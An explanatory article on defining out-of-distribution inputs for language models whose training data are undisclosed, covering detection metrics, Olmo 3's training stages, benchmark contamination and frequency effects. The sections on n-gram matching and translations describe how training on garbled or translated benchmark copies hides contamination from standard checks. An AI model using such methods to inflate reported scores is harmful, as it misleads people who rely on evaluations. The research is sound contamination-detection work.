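# What counts as out-of-distribution for generative language models when their training corpora are undisclosed

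## What does "out-of-distribution" mean for a classifier and for a language model?

In machine learning, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution of data on which a model trained, and in-distribution (ID) if it does. The difference matters because a model returns some output for any input, and high accuracy on familiar inputs is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017. Much of the work since then has concerned classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. Researchers also apply these terms to generative language models, which produce text. These models train in several stages on a large share of all public text, and most developers do not publish their training data. Researchers disagree about what OOD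 should mean for such a model, and it is hard to show that any given input is OOD.

### A classifier and its training distribution

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on photographs of 120 dog breeds, and a user uploads a photograph of a cat. All of the classifier's possible outputs are wrong, but it still divides its probability among the breeds and may put most of it on one with similar ears.

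The developer's photographs are a sample. The training distribution is what they sample from: it gives every possible photograph, together with its label, the probability of turning up in such a collection. Write p_ID(x) for the probability density of an input x under that distribution. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, a paper that proposes a detection method for text, use a standard definition: x is OOD if p_ID(x) < ε, where ε is a small threshold. A cat has almost no density in a collection of dog portraits, so it falls below any reasonable ε. (The definition has weaknesses of its own, which become serious with text.)

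Other definitions are based on origin. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), test data are OOD when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and test. This definition applies to a whole body of test data, whereas the density definition sorts single inputs, and the two can disagree. A hairless dog photographed from below is rare in the training collection but still belongs to it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point by separating OOD inputs from outliers, which may only lie in low-density regions of the training distribution. A labrador from another website has a different origin but may look like hundreds of the training pictures. To cover both usages, we can call an input ID if it comes from, or is typical of, a stated reference distribution, and OOD otherwise. The reference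 has to be stated because the same input can be ID for one distribution and OOD for another.

The cat is an example of semantic shift, in which the test data contain a class that the training data lack. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when the same breeds appear in night-time photographs or pencil drawings. If X is the input and Y is the label, covariate shift means that P(X) changes between training and test while P(Y|X), the rule that links a picture to its breed, stays the same. Semantic shift means that P(Y) changes, and P(X) usually changes with it, since pictures of a new class look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so an input can show one, both or neither.

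A classifier should decline an input from a new class, because none of its labels is right, but developers generally hope it will still recognize a familiar class in unfamiliar light. Yang and colleagues therefore describe semantic shift as the main target of detection research and call the detection of covariate shift controversial, except in high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where an operator may prefer to reject anything unlike the training images. They also offer a second definition, under which an input is OOD if the model cannot generalize to it or if nobody wants it to try. Whether an input is OOD thus depends partly on the classifier's purpose, but once that purpose is settled, the developer can check by reading the list of classes and looking through the training images.

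### How researchers score a detector

An OOD detector scores each input and flags it as OOD when the score crosses a threshold. The score only has to rank inputs in roughly the order that a probability density would. An old and simple choice is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. A lower value suggests more strongly that the input is OOD.

The literature often uses two metrics, which an invented example can illustrate. A detector scores 20 photographs of dogs, the ID inputs, with higher scores meaning more unusual inputs. Sixteen score between 5 and 36, and the other four score 40, 45, 52 and 81. Five photographs of cats, the OOD inputs, score as follows.

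| Score of the cat | Dogs with a lower score (of 20) | Result if the detector accepts scores up to 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 16 | accepted as ID |
| 49 | 18 | accepted as ID |
| 64 | 19 | flagged |
| 77 | 19 | flagged |
| 90 | 20 | flagged |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random ID input. The 5 cats and 20 dogs form 5 × 20 = 100 cat-dog pairs, and the cat has the higher score in 16 + 18 + 19 + 19 + 20 = 92 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92, compared with 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

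FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID at the threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. The threshold must be 52 for the detector to accept 19 of the 20 dogs (95%). At that threshold it also accepts two of the five cats, so FPR95 is 40%.

As the example shows, a high AUROC can go together with a poor FPR95. Hofmann and colleagues found the same when they tested a nearest-neighbour detector on a model that summarizes BBC news, using stories from Reddit as the OOD inputs. The detector's AUROC was 0.945, yet at the 95% threshold it accepted 51% of the Reddit stories. FPR95 also depends on which class an author calls "positive". Usually, the positive result is accepting an input as ID. If cats were the positive class, FPR95 would instead be the share of dogs flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the cats,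 which is 20% in the example.

Both metrics require knowing in advance which test inputs are OOD, which is easy to arrange for classifiers. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier only on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measures an image's distance from the training images in the network's internal features got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network had never had to learn what separates a dog from a cat. This failure is clear only because the experimenters chose the training classes and so knew that the dogs were OOD.

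### From categories to tokens

A language model also performs a kind of classification. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its basic task is next-token prediction: given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. To produce a text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, write the probability of an output y₁ … y_T for an input x as a product:

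p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|y₁, x) × … × p(y_T|y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

Each factor is one classification over the vocabulary. The model first learns these probabilities by predicting the next token in its pretraining corpus, a large body of text.

Every text that reaches a language model consists of tokens from its vocabulary, and the correct next token is always in the vocabulary too. The vocabulary is therefore unlike the classifier's 120 breeds, none of which fit the cat. Semantic shift in the classifier's sense cannot arise for a general-purpose chatbot, because it has no list of classes for an input to fall outside. If a developer gives the model a narrow job with such a list, such as sorting complaints into five types, a complaint of a sixth type is OOD in the classifier's sense.

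Covariate shift is also hard to apply to language models. It means that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, so inputs and labels must be separate. In running text, the token that the model predicts at one position is part of its input at the next. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems on new data, notes that in language modelling a change in P(X) directly changes P(Y|X), and calls this a full shift. Prompting can also turn a change in the rule from inputs to labels into a change of input. The same sentence might deserve the label "negative" in a sentiment task and "positive" in a task that looks for toxic language. Switching between these tasks changes the rule for an ordinary classifier, but a chatbot's user writes the task into the prompt, so the input changes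 instead.

If an input counted as OOD whenever the model had never seen that exact string, nearly every input would be OOD. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the strings in any corpus. Olmo 3, a recent model whose developers have published all its data, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in its first and largest stage, which contain at most about 6 × 10¹² distinct 20-token strings. Famous quotations and legal boilerplate recur word for word, but almost any other prompt of a few sentences is new.

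Language models can often respond sensibly to strings that are not in their training data. In an online discussion of this question, one writer made up a "fnurzle", a round, pink, glass, noisy, corrugated and sparkly object measuring 2.5 inches across, and asked a language model what would happen if one were dropped in a living room. The model replied that it would probably shatter, perhaps noisily, and that the pieces might scatter or roll. The string was surely absent from the training data, and adding more adjectives would remove any doubt. The answer was still sensible, presumably because the corpus contains many definitions, many descriptions of glass objects and many accounts of things falling and breaking. The same writer thought that some inputs do seem OOD, such as 1,700 repetitions of the word "transom" followed by a question mark, but was unsure whether ordinary language ever is.

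That uncertainty is common in the research literature. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between ID and OOD as having become blurry now that models train on web-scale text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) starts from the same difficulty and at first avoids it by using a small, known training corpus, which makes the boundary sharp. The researchers train a character-level model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and then test it on stories with added spelling mistakes. Since GPT-4's stories should contain almost no typos, a misspelt word is OOD relative to that corpus, and the researchers can vary the number of misspellings. The paper later treats jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and unusual language styles as further forms of OOD. For a model trained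 on much of the web, that is a looser claim than the one about typos, because the web contains many odd styles and, by now, many jailbreaks.

### The prompt or the output

A classifier picks its output from a known list, so only its input can be out-of-distribution, whereas a language model's output is text and can be out-of-distribution too. Ren and colleagues found a clear example in a summarization model trained on BBC articles. When given CNN articles, it often summarized them as "All images are copyrighted". The input was quite close to the training articles, but the output did not resemble a proper summary. An early error can also lead to more errors later in the text, because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next.

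Ren and colleagues therefore scored inputs and outputs separately. They took each text's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, and measured its distance from the embeddings of the training articles or, for outputs, of the training summaries. With CNN and Daily Mail articles as the OOD set, the plain version of this distance had an AUROC of 0.651 on the articles and 0.944 on the generated summaries. In translation, most of their scores gave a clearer signal on the inputs. Results also conflict within summarization. Hofmann and colleagues used a similar distance, also on a BBC-trained summarizer with CNN and Daily Mail articles, and got a higher AUROC for articles (0.690) than for summaries (0.627). Details such as which summaries serve as the reference may explain some of the difference. In any case, a claim that "the model was OOD" could refer to its inputs or its outputs.

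### Which training stage supplies the distribution

In the summarization experiments, "OOD" means OOD relative to the BBC articles used in the model's last round of training. But the model had already been pretrained on other text, and a CNN article may not be OOD relative to that text. The same ambiguity affects every released chatbot, because each was trained on several very different datasets in succession.

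*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of the model of the same name, built at the Allen Institute for AI. The model is first pretrained, mostly on web pages, scientific PDFs and code. It is then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected and synthetic text, a stage called "midtraining", and on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, depending on the model's size. Post-training, which shapes the version people use, has three steps. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers to requests. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones.

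The same text can be rare relative to one of a model's training distributions and ordinary relative to another. The request "Make this email to my landlord sound firmer" is uncommon among web pages, papers and program files but routine in instruction tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 302,406 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, in an instruction set of 2.1 million examples, or about one in seven. The reverse is probably true of a page of server logs with no question attached.

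The training stages also overlap. About 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens are instruction data, included deliberately to prepare for post-training. For the Tülu 3 part of these data, Ettinger and colleagues joined the messages with blank lines and left out the special markers that separate user from assistant in a finished chatbot. A model at that point has seen many requests but few or none in chat format, so the content of a chat prompt can be familiar while its format is still new. The markers are so closely tied to post-training that *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) used the opening ones alone as a prompt in its attempt to extract instruction data from OLMo 2, an earlier model in the series.

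Even within pretraining, developers construct the distribution. The Olmo team started from a pool of about 9 trillion tokens and selected a mix of about 6 trillion. They gave science and software far more weight than those subjects have on the web, and they repeated pages that a quality classifier rated highly. Their example curve drops the lowest-rated 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times. Typical web text may therefore be unusual in the training data.

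Preference training and reinforcement learning complicate the idea of a training distribution in other ways. The worse answer in a preference pair is in the training data, but training on the pair lowers its probability relative to the better one, so a text's presence in the data no longer implies that the model is likely to produce it. Reinforcement learning has a fixed set of prompts but no fixed set of answers, because the model generates the answers it learns from, and these change as it trains. *WildTrace* (2026), for instance, trained an Olmo 3 model this way for 450 steps, sampling eight answers from the model for each prompt. Comparing a new output with the "training distribution" of this stage would require a record of everything the model generated during it.

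A claim that an input is OOD for a language model is incomplete unless it specifies a training stage, because the right stage for comparison depends on the question. Pretraining and midtraining matter most when asking whether a fact could have appeared in a model's training data. The post-training data are the better comparison when asking whether a refusal learned in post-training will hold for an odd request. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls this choice of stage the locus of the shift. It distinguishes, among others, a gap between pretraining and test data from a gap between fine-tuning and test data, where fine-tuning is any further training after pretraining.

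### What depends on the label

The most direct use of the OOD label is to decide when a model should not answer. Ren and colleagues combine an OOD score with the model's own probabilities to decide whether to output a summary, and Hofmann and colleagues suggest telling the user that no output is possible. Products have been slow to adopt this. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) compared six tools for filtering the inputs and outputs of language models, and only one covered OOD inputs. A filter that uses the wrong reference distribution can block a harmless made-up word such as "fnurzle", and it can also pass a familiar-looking news story to a model that will summarize it as a copyright notice.

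The label also supports claims about generalization. If a model solves problems unlike any in its training data, that is evidence that it can do more than recall. If the problems were in the data, the same score may show only that the model memorized them. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* examined 619 experiments in 449 papers and found a growing share with what it calls an assumed shift, meaning that the experimenters assumed the test data differed from the training data without checking. These cases are concentrated in experiments that test a pretrained model without further training, which is how most people now use language models. Often the experimenters could not check. For example, BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes several tasks meant to measure generalization, but its creators ran them on models whose training data were not public.

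## Is an input in-distribution if the training corpus contains something like it?

An input can be defined as ID for a language model, relative to its training corpus, if at least one training text matches it, and OOD otherwise. Anyone who has the corpus can apply this definition by searching it, but they must first choose what counts as a match. The strictest option is an identical string. Looser options are a shared sequence of words, a paraphrase or translation, a text that poses the same underlying problem, and a text on the same topic.

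Whether an input is in-distribution can depend on what counts as a match. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes an exercise to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere. Olmo 3's pretraining data contain a C function that is meant to do the same thing. The exercise is therefore in-distribution if a program in another language counts as a match, but not if a match requires shared wording.

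A useful standard must classify some inputs as in-distribution and others as out-of-distribution. An input's classification should help predict how well the model will handle it.

### Identical strings and shared word sequences

Nearly every prompt would be OOD if only identical strings matched, so researchers usually compare n-grams, shorter sequences of n consecutive tokens or words. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) count a text as a member of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram with any training text. Setting n to the length of the text requires an exact match. Setting n to 1 makes a text a member if the corpus contains any one of its tokens. Even requiring the corpus to contain every word in the text would exclude little. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared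 the vocabulary of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with 60 billion tokens from each of two web corpora. In both cases, 99.99% of the vocabulary occurred at least once.

Developers who screen their training data for test items look for shared sequences of intermediate length. GPT-3's developers used 13 words, Llama 3's used 8 tokens, and GPT-4's used 50 characters. Shorter sequences produce accidental matches. If five words were enough, for example, any two texts containing "at the end of the" would match. But if the sequence is too long, the screen misses a copy in which somebody has changed a word every line or two.

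Liu and colleagues tested how much n-gram matching misses. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the documents for which it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. They deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred in the corpus and trained new models from scratch on what was left. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word, even though all of these sequences were OOD by the exact-string standard.

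The explanation was near-duplicates left in the corpus. The researchers searched for texts within 20 edits of a few randomly chosen surviving sequences and found some every time. A stricter filter, which deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, reduced the survivors to about 1%. Many of those were patterns a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-match version of the experiment with OLMo-2-1B and found that many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts circulate in many slightly different copies, so deleting one wording presumably leaves the others in place.

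Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this weakness deliberately. They took texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent to be in the models' training data, such as a news article and a blog post, and fine-tuned existing models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In one variant, random tokens replaced about half of the original tokens, yet even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the clean text verbatim. A developer could therefore train on garbled copies of a benchmark and truthfully report no n-gram overlap.

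### Paraphrases and translations

A paraphrase shares few long n-grams with the original and a translation usually shares none, but both have the same content. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, tested whether training on translated test questions helps a model answer the originals. They fine-tuned four small models on English questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, along with Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items. They then gave the models the English test.

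All four models scored higher as the share of translated items grew. Between 0% and 100%, Mistral's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama's from 33.2% to 43.1% and Qwen's from 55.3% to 58.1%. Gemma's rose from 22.0% to 28.4%, which means little because both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The models in the 0% condition received no Arabic questions, so part of the gain may come from extra practice at exam questions rather than from these particular items. On XQuAD, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, the effect differed from model to model. The MMLU results still suggest that under a definition that excludes translations, some inputs will count as OOD even though a model has learned from their content. Most of the signals outsiders use to infer contamination without the corpus also failed to reveal the Arabic items.

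### Texts that pose the same problem

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of benchmark items. A semantic duplicate may look nothing like the test item, but a model that learns to solve the duplicate can also solve the item. Contamination means that the training data contains test items or their equivalents, and the researchers call it "soft" when the equivalents are semantic duplicates.

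They examined MBPP and three other benchmarks. CodeForces consists of competitive programming problems. ZebraLogic consists of logic grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, say, who lives in which house and owns which pet. They also used the murder mysteries from MuSR, which are long stories generated from a logical tree of facts. In each story, one of two suspects is guilty.

The researchers started with a 1% random sample of the pretraining and midtraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 GB of text in total. They used an embedding model to turn each of these texts and each benchmark item into a vector. They then computed the cosine similarity between every item and every text, which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

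Two texts can be highly similar without posing the same problem, so the researchers used language models to judge the closest candidates for MBPP and CodeForces. For each item, they took the 0.1% most similar texts in each of five training datasets and submitted 100 of them for judging, either the closest 100 or a random selection. Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified each pair, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs Flash accepted. Semantic duplicates were almost absent at similarities below about 0.35 but made up 60–85% of the pairs above 0.8.

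The judge checked the 100 closest candidates per dataset and found at least one semantic duplicate for 100% of MBPP items and 75.9% of CodeForces items. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent. When the training problem was more general than the test item and therefore covered it, the judge missed 30.4% of pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues describe their shares as lower bounds because the judge missed more pairs than it wrongly accepted and because most of the corpus was not in the sample.

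That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because an item counts as having a duplicate if the judge accepts even one candidate. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of non-duplicates and its errors are independent, 100 non-duplicates will produce at least one false match with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The recheck by Gemini 3 Pro should remove many false matches. The MBPP result is also robust because about 90% of its items have a duplicate even if the judge checks only the closest match. For CodeForces the figure is 28.4%, so its 75.9% depends much more on long lists of candidates. The hand-labelled CodeForces pairs show few false acceptances, but each category had only 23 problems.

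The shares also depend on how loosely one defines "the same problem". The researchers sorted 2,350 of the accepted pairs by how the training text related to the test item.

| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
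| Same task in another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem statement, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

If only paraphrases and translations counted, about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs would qualify. Whether the others should count is debatable. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training text is about finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 makes the problems identical, but a model that has learned the second problem still has to find this substitution, which is arguably the hard part. The judge's instructions for CodeForces were looser than the definition of a semantic duplicate,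 because a pair could pass if the training problem supplied an important insight for a major part of the test problem. The judge compared tasks and ignored solutions, so it accepted the C function for the volume of a sphere even though that function has a bug (C rounds 4/3 down to 1).

Developers' usual filters remove few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published decontamination procedures, which remove test items from training data, and applied them to the confirmed pairs. The most effective, GPT-4's 50-character match, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Olmo 3's own procedure removed 5.8% and 0.1%, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Nearly all disclosed procedures compare wording, so they are unlikely to catch a problem that is worded differently but has the same solution.

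The search also found exact copies that the Olmo team's filters should have caught. The reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set word for word, including at least 70% of the puzzles with grids of 4×4 or larger. (The Olmo team has since corrected this.) Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% before reinforcement learning to 32.9% after it, and the researchers think that the copies probably caused the increase. Even so, the model failed about two thirds of the test after training on about half of it, so a puzzle can be in the corpus verbatim and still be too hard for the model.

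### Training on duplicates and testing on the rest

Finding a duplicate does not show that it affected the model, so Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original items from that half ("seen") and from the other half ("unseen"). The training examples included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Some models trained on exact copies and others on synthetic semantic duplicates, such as a new murder story with the same solution but different facts about the innocent suspect. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned on the real, non-duplicate training texts closest to the benchmark items in embedding space. The last column below gives the score on a control benchmark from a related field: detective stories (TrueDetective) for MuSR, science questions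 (ARC-Challenge) for ZebraLogic and Python problems (HumanEval) for MBPP.

| Benchmark and fine-tuning data | Seen items (%) | Unseen items (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR: similar texts (two sets) | – | 68.6 and 65.3 | 25.1 and 26.7 |
| ZebraLogic: no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
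| ZebraLogic: exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates (paraphrases) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic: similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP: no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP: similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by over 20 percentage points on unseen mysteries, as much as on seen ones, while the control stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to other items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The model had never trained on a version of the unseen mysteries, so memory of individual stories cannot explain the gain on them. It had probably learned how this type of mystery works, partly from the worked solutions. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the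 solutions instead, MuSR accuracy rose only to about 82%.

The evidence that the generalization was shallow is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show whether the model has improved at detective stories. ARC-Challenge tests science knowledge, which has little to do with ZebraLogic's logic grids, and many of the "unseen" ZebraLogic puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, is the best of the three, and the gains did transfer to it. Training on the semantic duplicates raised its score from 55.3% to 67.0%.

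The researchers also tested a more realistic level of contamination. They estimated that 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP item, and they applied this rate to MuSR because they had found no duplicates of it in Olmo 3's data. They fine-tuned base models (models without post-training) on 10,000 instruction examples. The contaminated version replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates of 125 mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 62.4% on unseen mysteries with the contaminated data and 51.0% with the clean data. Qwen3 8B scored 68.9% and 59.0%, and Qwen3.5 9B scored 74.7% and 63.3%. For Olmo 3, the two versions were level after five passes, and part of the final gap came from the clean version getting worse. The rate is realistic for each item, but it makes murder mysteries 5% of the training data, a large share for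 one type of puzzle.

### Items whose siblings are in the training data

These results show a problem with any definition that checks inputs one at a time. The unseen MuSR stories are statistically as ID as any others, because the same procedure generated them and the originals of the training stories, and the researchers split the stories in half at random. But an item-by-item search would label the unseen stories OOD relative to the fine-tuning data, because those data contained no duplicates of them.

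A developer who trains a classifier on some photographs of dogs usually keeps others back to test it, and these held-out photographs are in-distribution (ID) even though none of them is in the training set. Likewise, removing every copy and paraphrase of a test item from a language model's training corpus does not make the item out-of-distribution (OOD) if other items from the same source remain. A high score on such items may then show only that the model generalizes within the benchmark.

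Spiesberger and colleagues discuss an objection to worrying about this. Developers may no longer aim for OOD generalization and may instead try to bring every common task into the training distribution. If they succeeded, the model would be useful even if all its generalization were shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this but reply that developers should then openly say they have given up the usual separation of training and test data. They add that interpolating well between training examples may not be equivalent in practice to generalizing beyond them.

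Counting an item as ID whenever the corpus contains text on the same topic would be a looser standard than requiring siblings, and it would leave almost nothing OOD for a model with a corpus as broad as Olmo 3's. The fine-tuning runs on similar texts also suggest that a shared topic does little to improve accuracy. They changed the MuSR and MBPP scores by less than three points and lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points.

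This null result has limits. The closest texts the researchers found for MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The drop on ZebraLogic suggests that the fine-tuning itself hurt performance somewhat, which could hide a small benefit. On unseen MBPP items, the score was 53.6% after fine-tuning on semantic duplicates and 48.8% after fine-tuning on merely similar texts, a difference of less than five points when each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The difference on MuSR is much clearer, but it is between duplicates and texts that were not very similar.

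### Frequency as a graded measure

All the standards so far are binary, so they don't distinguish a text that occurs once in the corpus from one that occurs a million times. An alternative is to count the matches and treat familiarity as a matter of degree.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration by testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. All 25 possible shifts require the same procedure, but people use some more often than others. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues counted examples in C4, a public web corpus. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide text such as spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences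 with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13, but only 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with every other shift.

A yes-or-no standard works badly here. If any shift cipher counts as a match for any other, a shift of 2 is in-distribution and GPT-4's failure on it is surprising. If only the same shift counts, a single example of a shift of 2 in the corpus would put it in the same category as a shift of 3.

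Smaller differences in frequency also had an effect. The word game Pig Latin moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay". Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, another public corpus, McCoy and colleagues found 68 examples with "way", 46 with "ay", 26 with "yay" and 8 with "hay". GPT-4's accuracy at producing these variants rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%.

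The probability of the correct answer also mattered. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence but only 13% when it was a jumble of words, so a familiar task can still require an unfamiliar output. These are old models, and *Embers of Autoregression* predicts such effects only where a model still makes errors. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated four of the tasks with o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason. It found that o1 did much better but was still more accurate when the correct answer was a probable text.

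Researchers have since measured frequency in the actual training data of open-data models. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) counted facts in OLMo's corpus and tested the model at different points in training. The probability of correct recall rose with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. This correlation appeared early in training and grew stronger over time.

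In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 models multiple-choice questions about common entities and about rare ones, whose names occurred exactly once in the pretraining corpus. For rare facts, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal states scored 84%, while the models' answers scored 54%. The facts were in the corpus, and the models seem to have retained some information about them, but they often failed to use it in their answers.

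*LUMOS* also reports a large gap between seen and unseen facts. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80–83% of questions based on its training data and about 44% of questions about later events. This gap exaggerates the effect of exposure because the unseen set contained only questions that OLMo 2 models had already failed. Ye and colleagues had removed every unseen question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly at least once in 11 open-ended attempts, to exclude facts that might have leaked into the corpus.

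A model can also answer correctly based on word frequency, without having learned the relevant fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on comparisons such as which of two countries has the larger area. In the first 1,000 training steps, a heuristic based on how often the names occur in the corpus explained the model's answers best. Such a heuristic gives the right answer whenever the more frequently mentioned country is also the larger one.

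How often a model must see something before it learns it depends on the model's size. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed a simplified model that learns a mixture of regression tasks. Each task k makes up a share π_k of the training data, and its solution consists of several features. If λ_{k,j} is the amount of error on task k that feature j removes, the utility of the feature for the whole mixture is

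u_{k,j} = π_k × λ_{k,j}

A model with room for N features minimizes its overall error by keeping the N features with the highest utility. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%. Suppose also that each task's features reduce the error on that task by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task then have utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the best feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A model with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, while a model with room for five starts to learn it.

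Huang and colleagues then tested this idea on language models. They added new tasks at controlled frequencies to Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus, and trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Updates from common tasks interfered more with what the smaller models had learned from rare ones. An input that is familiar enough for one model can therefore be too rare for another trained on the same corpus.

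Measuring how often something like an input appears in a corpus requires first deciding what counts as a match. For example, the word "fnurzle" has a frequency of zero, but descriptions of glass objects falling and breaking are common. Similarly, ciphers with a shift of 2 are rare, but shift ciphers in general are less rare. McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that the narrower count predicted GPT-4's performance better. The broader count would be more relevant for a model that had learned the general procedure.

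Counting also requires the corpus, or a good substitute for it. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) counted entities in Dolma and applied these counts to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, whose overlap with Dolma is unknown. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) instead estimated frequencies from a model's internal representations. A substitute corpus can mislead. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in C4. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents, with fewer forum posts and more texts that explain ciphers.

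## Can the model's own probabilities or internal states identify unfamiliar inputs?

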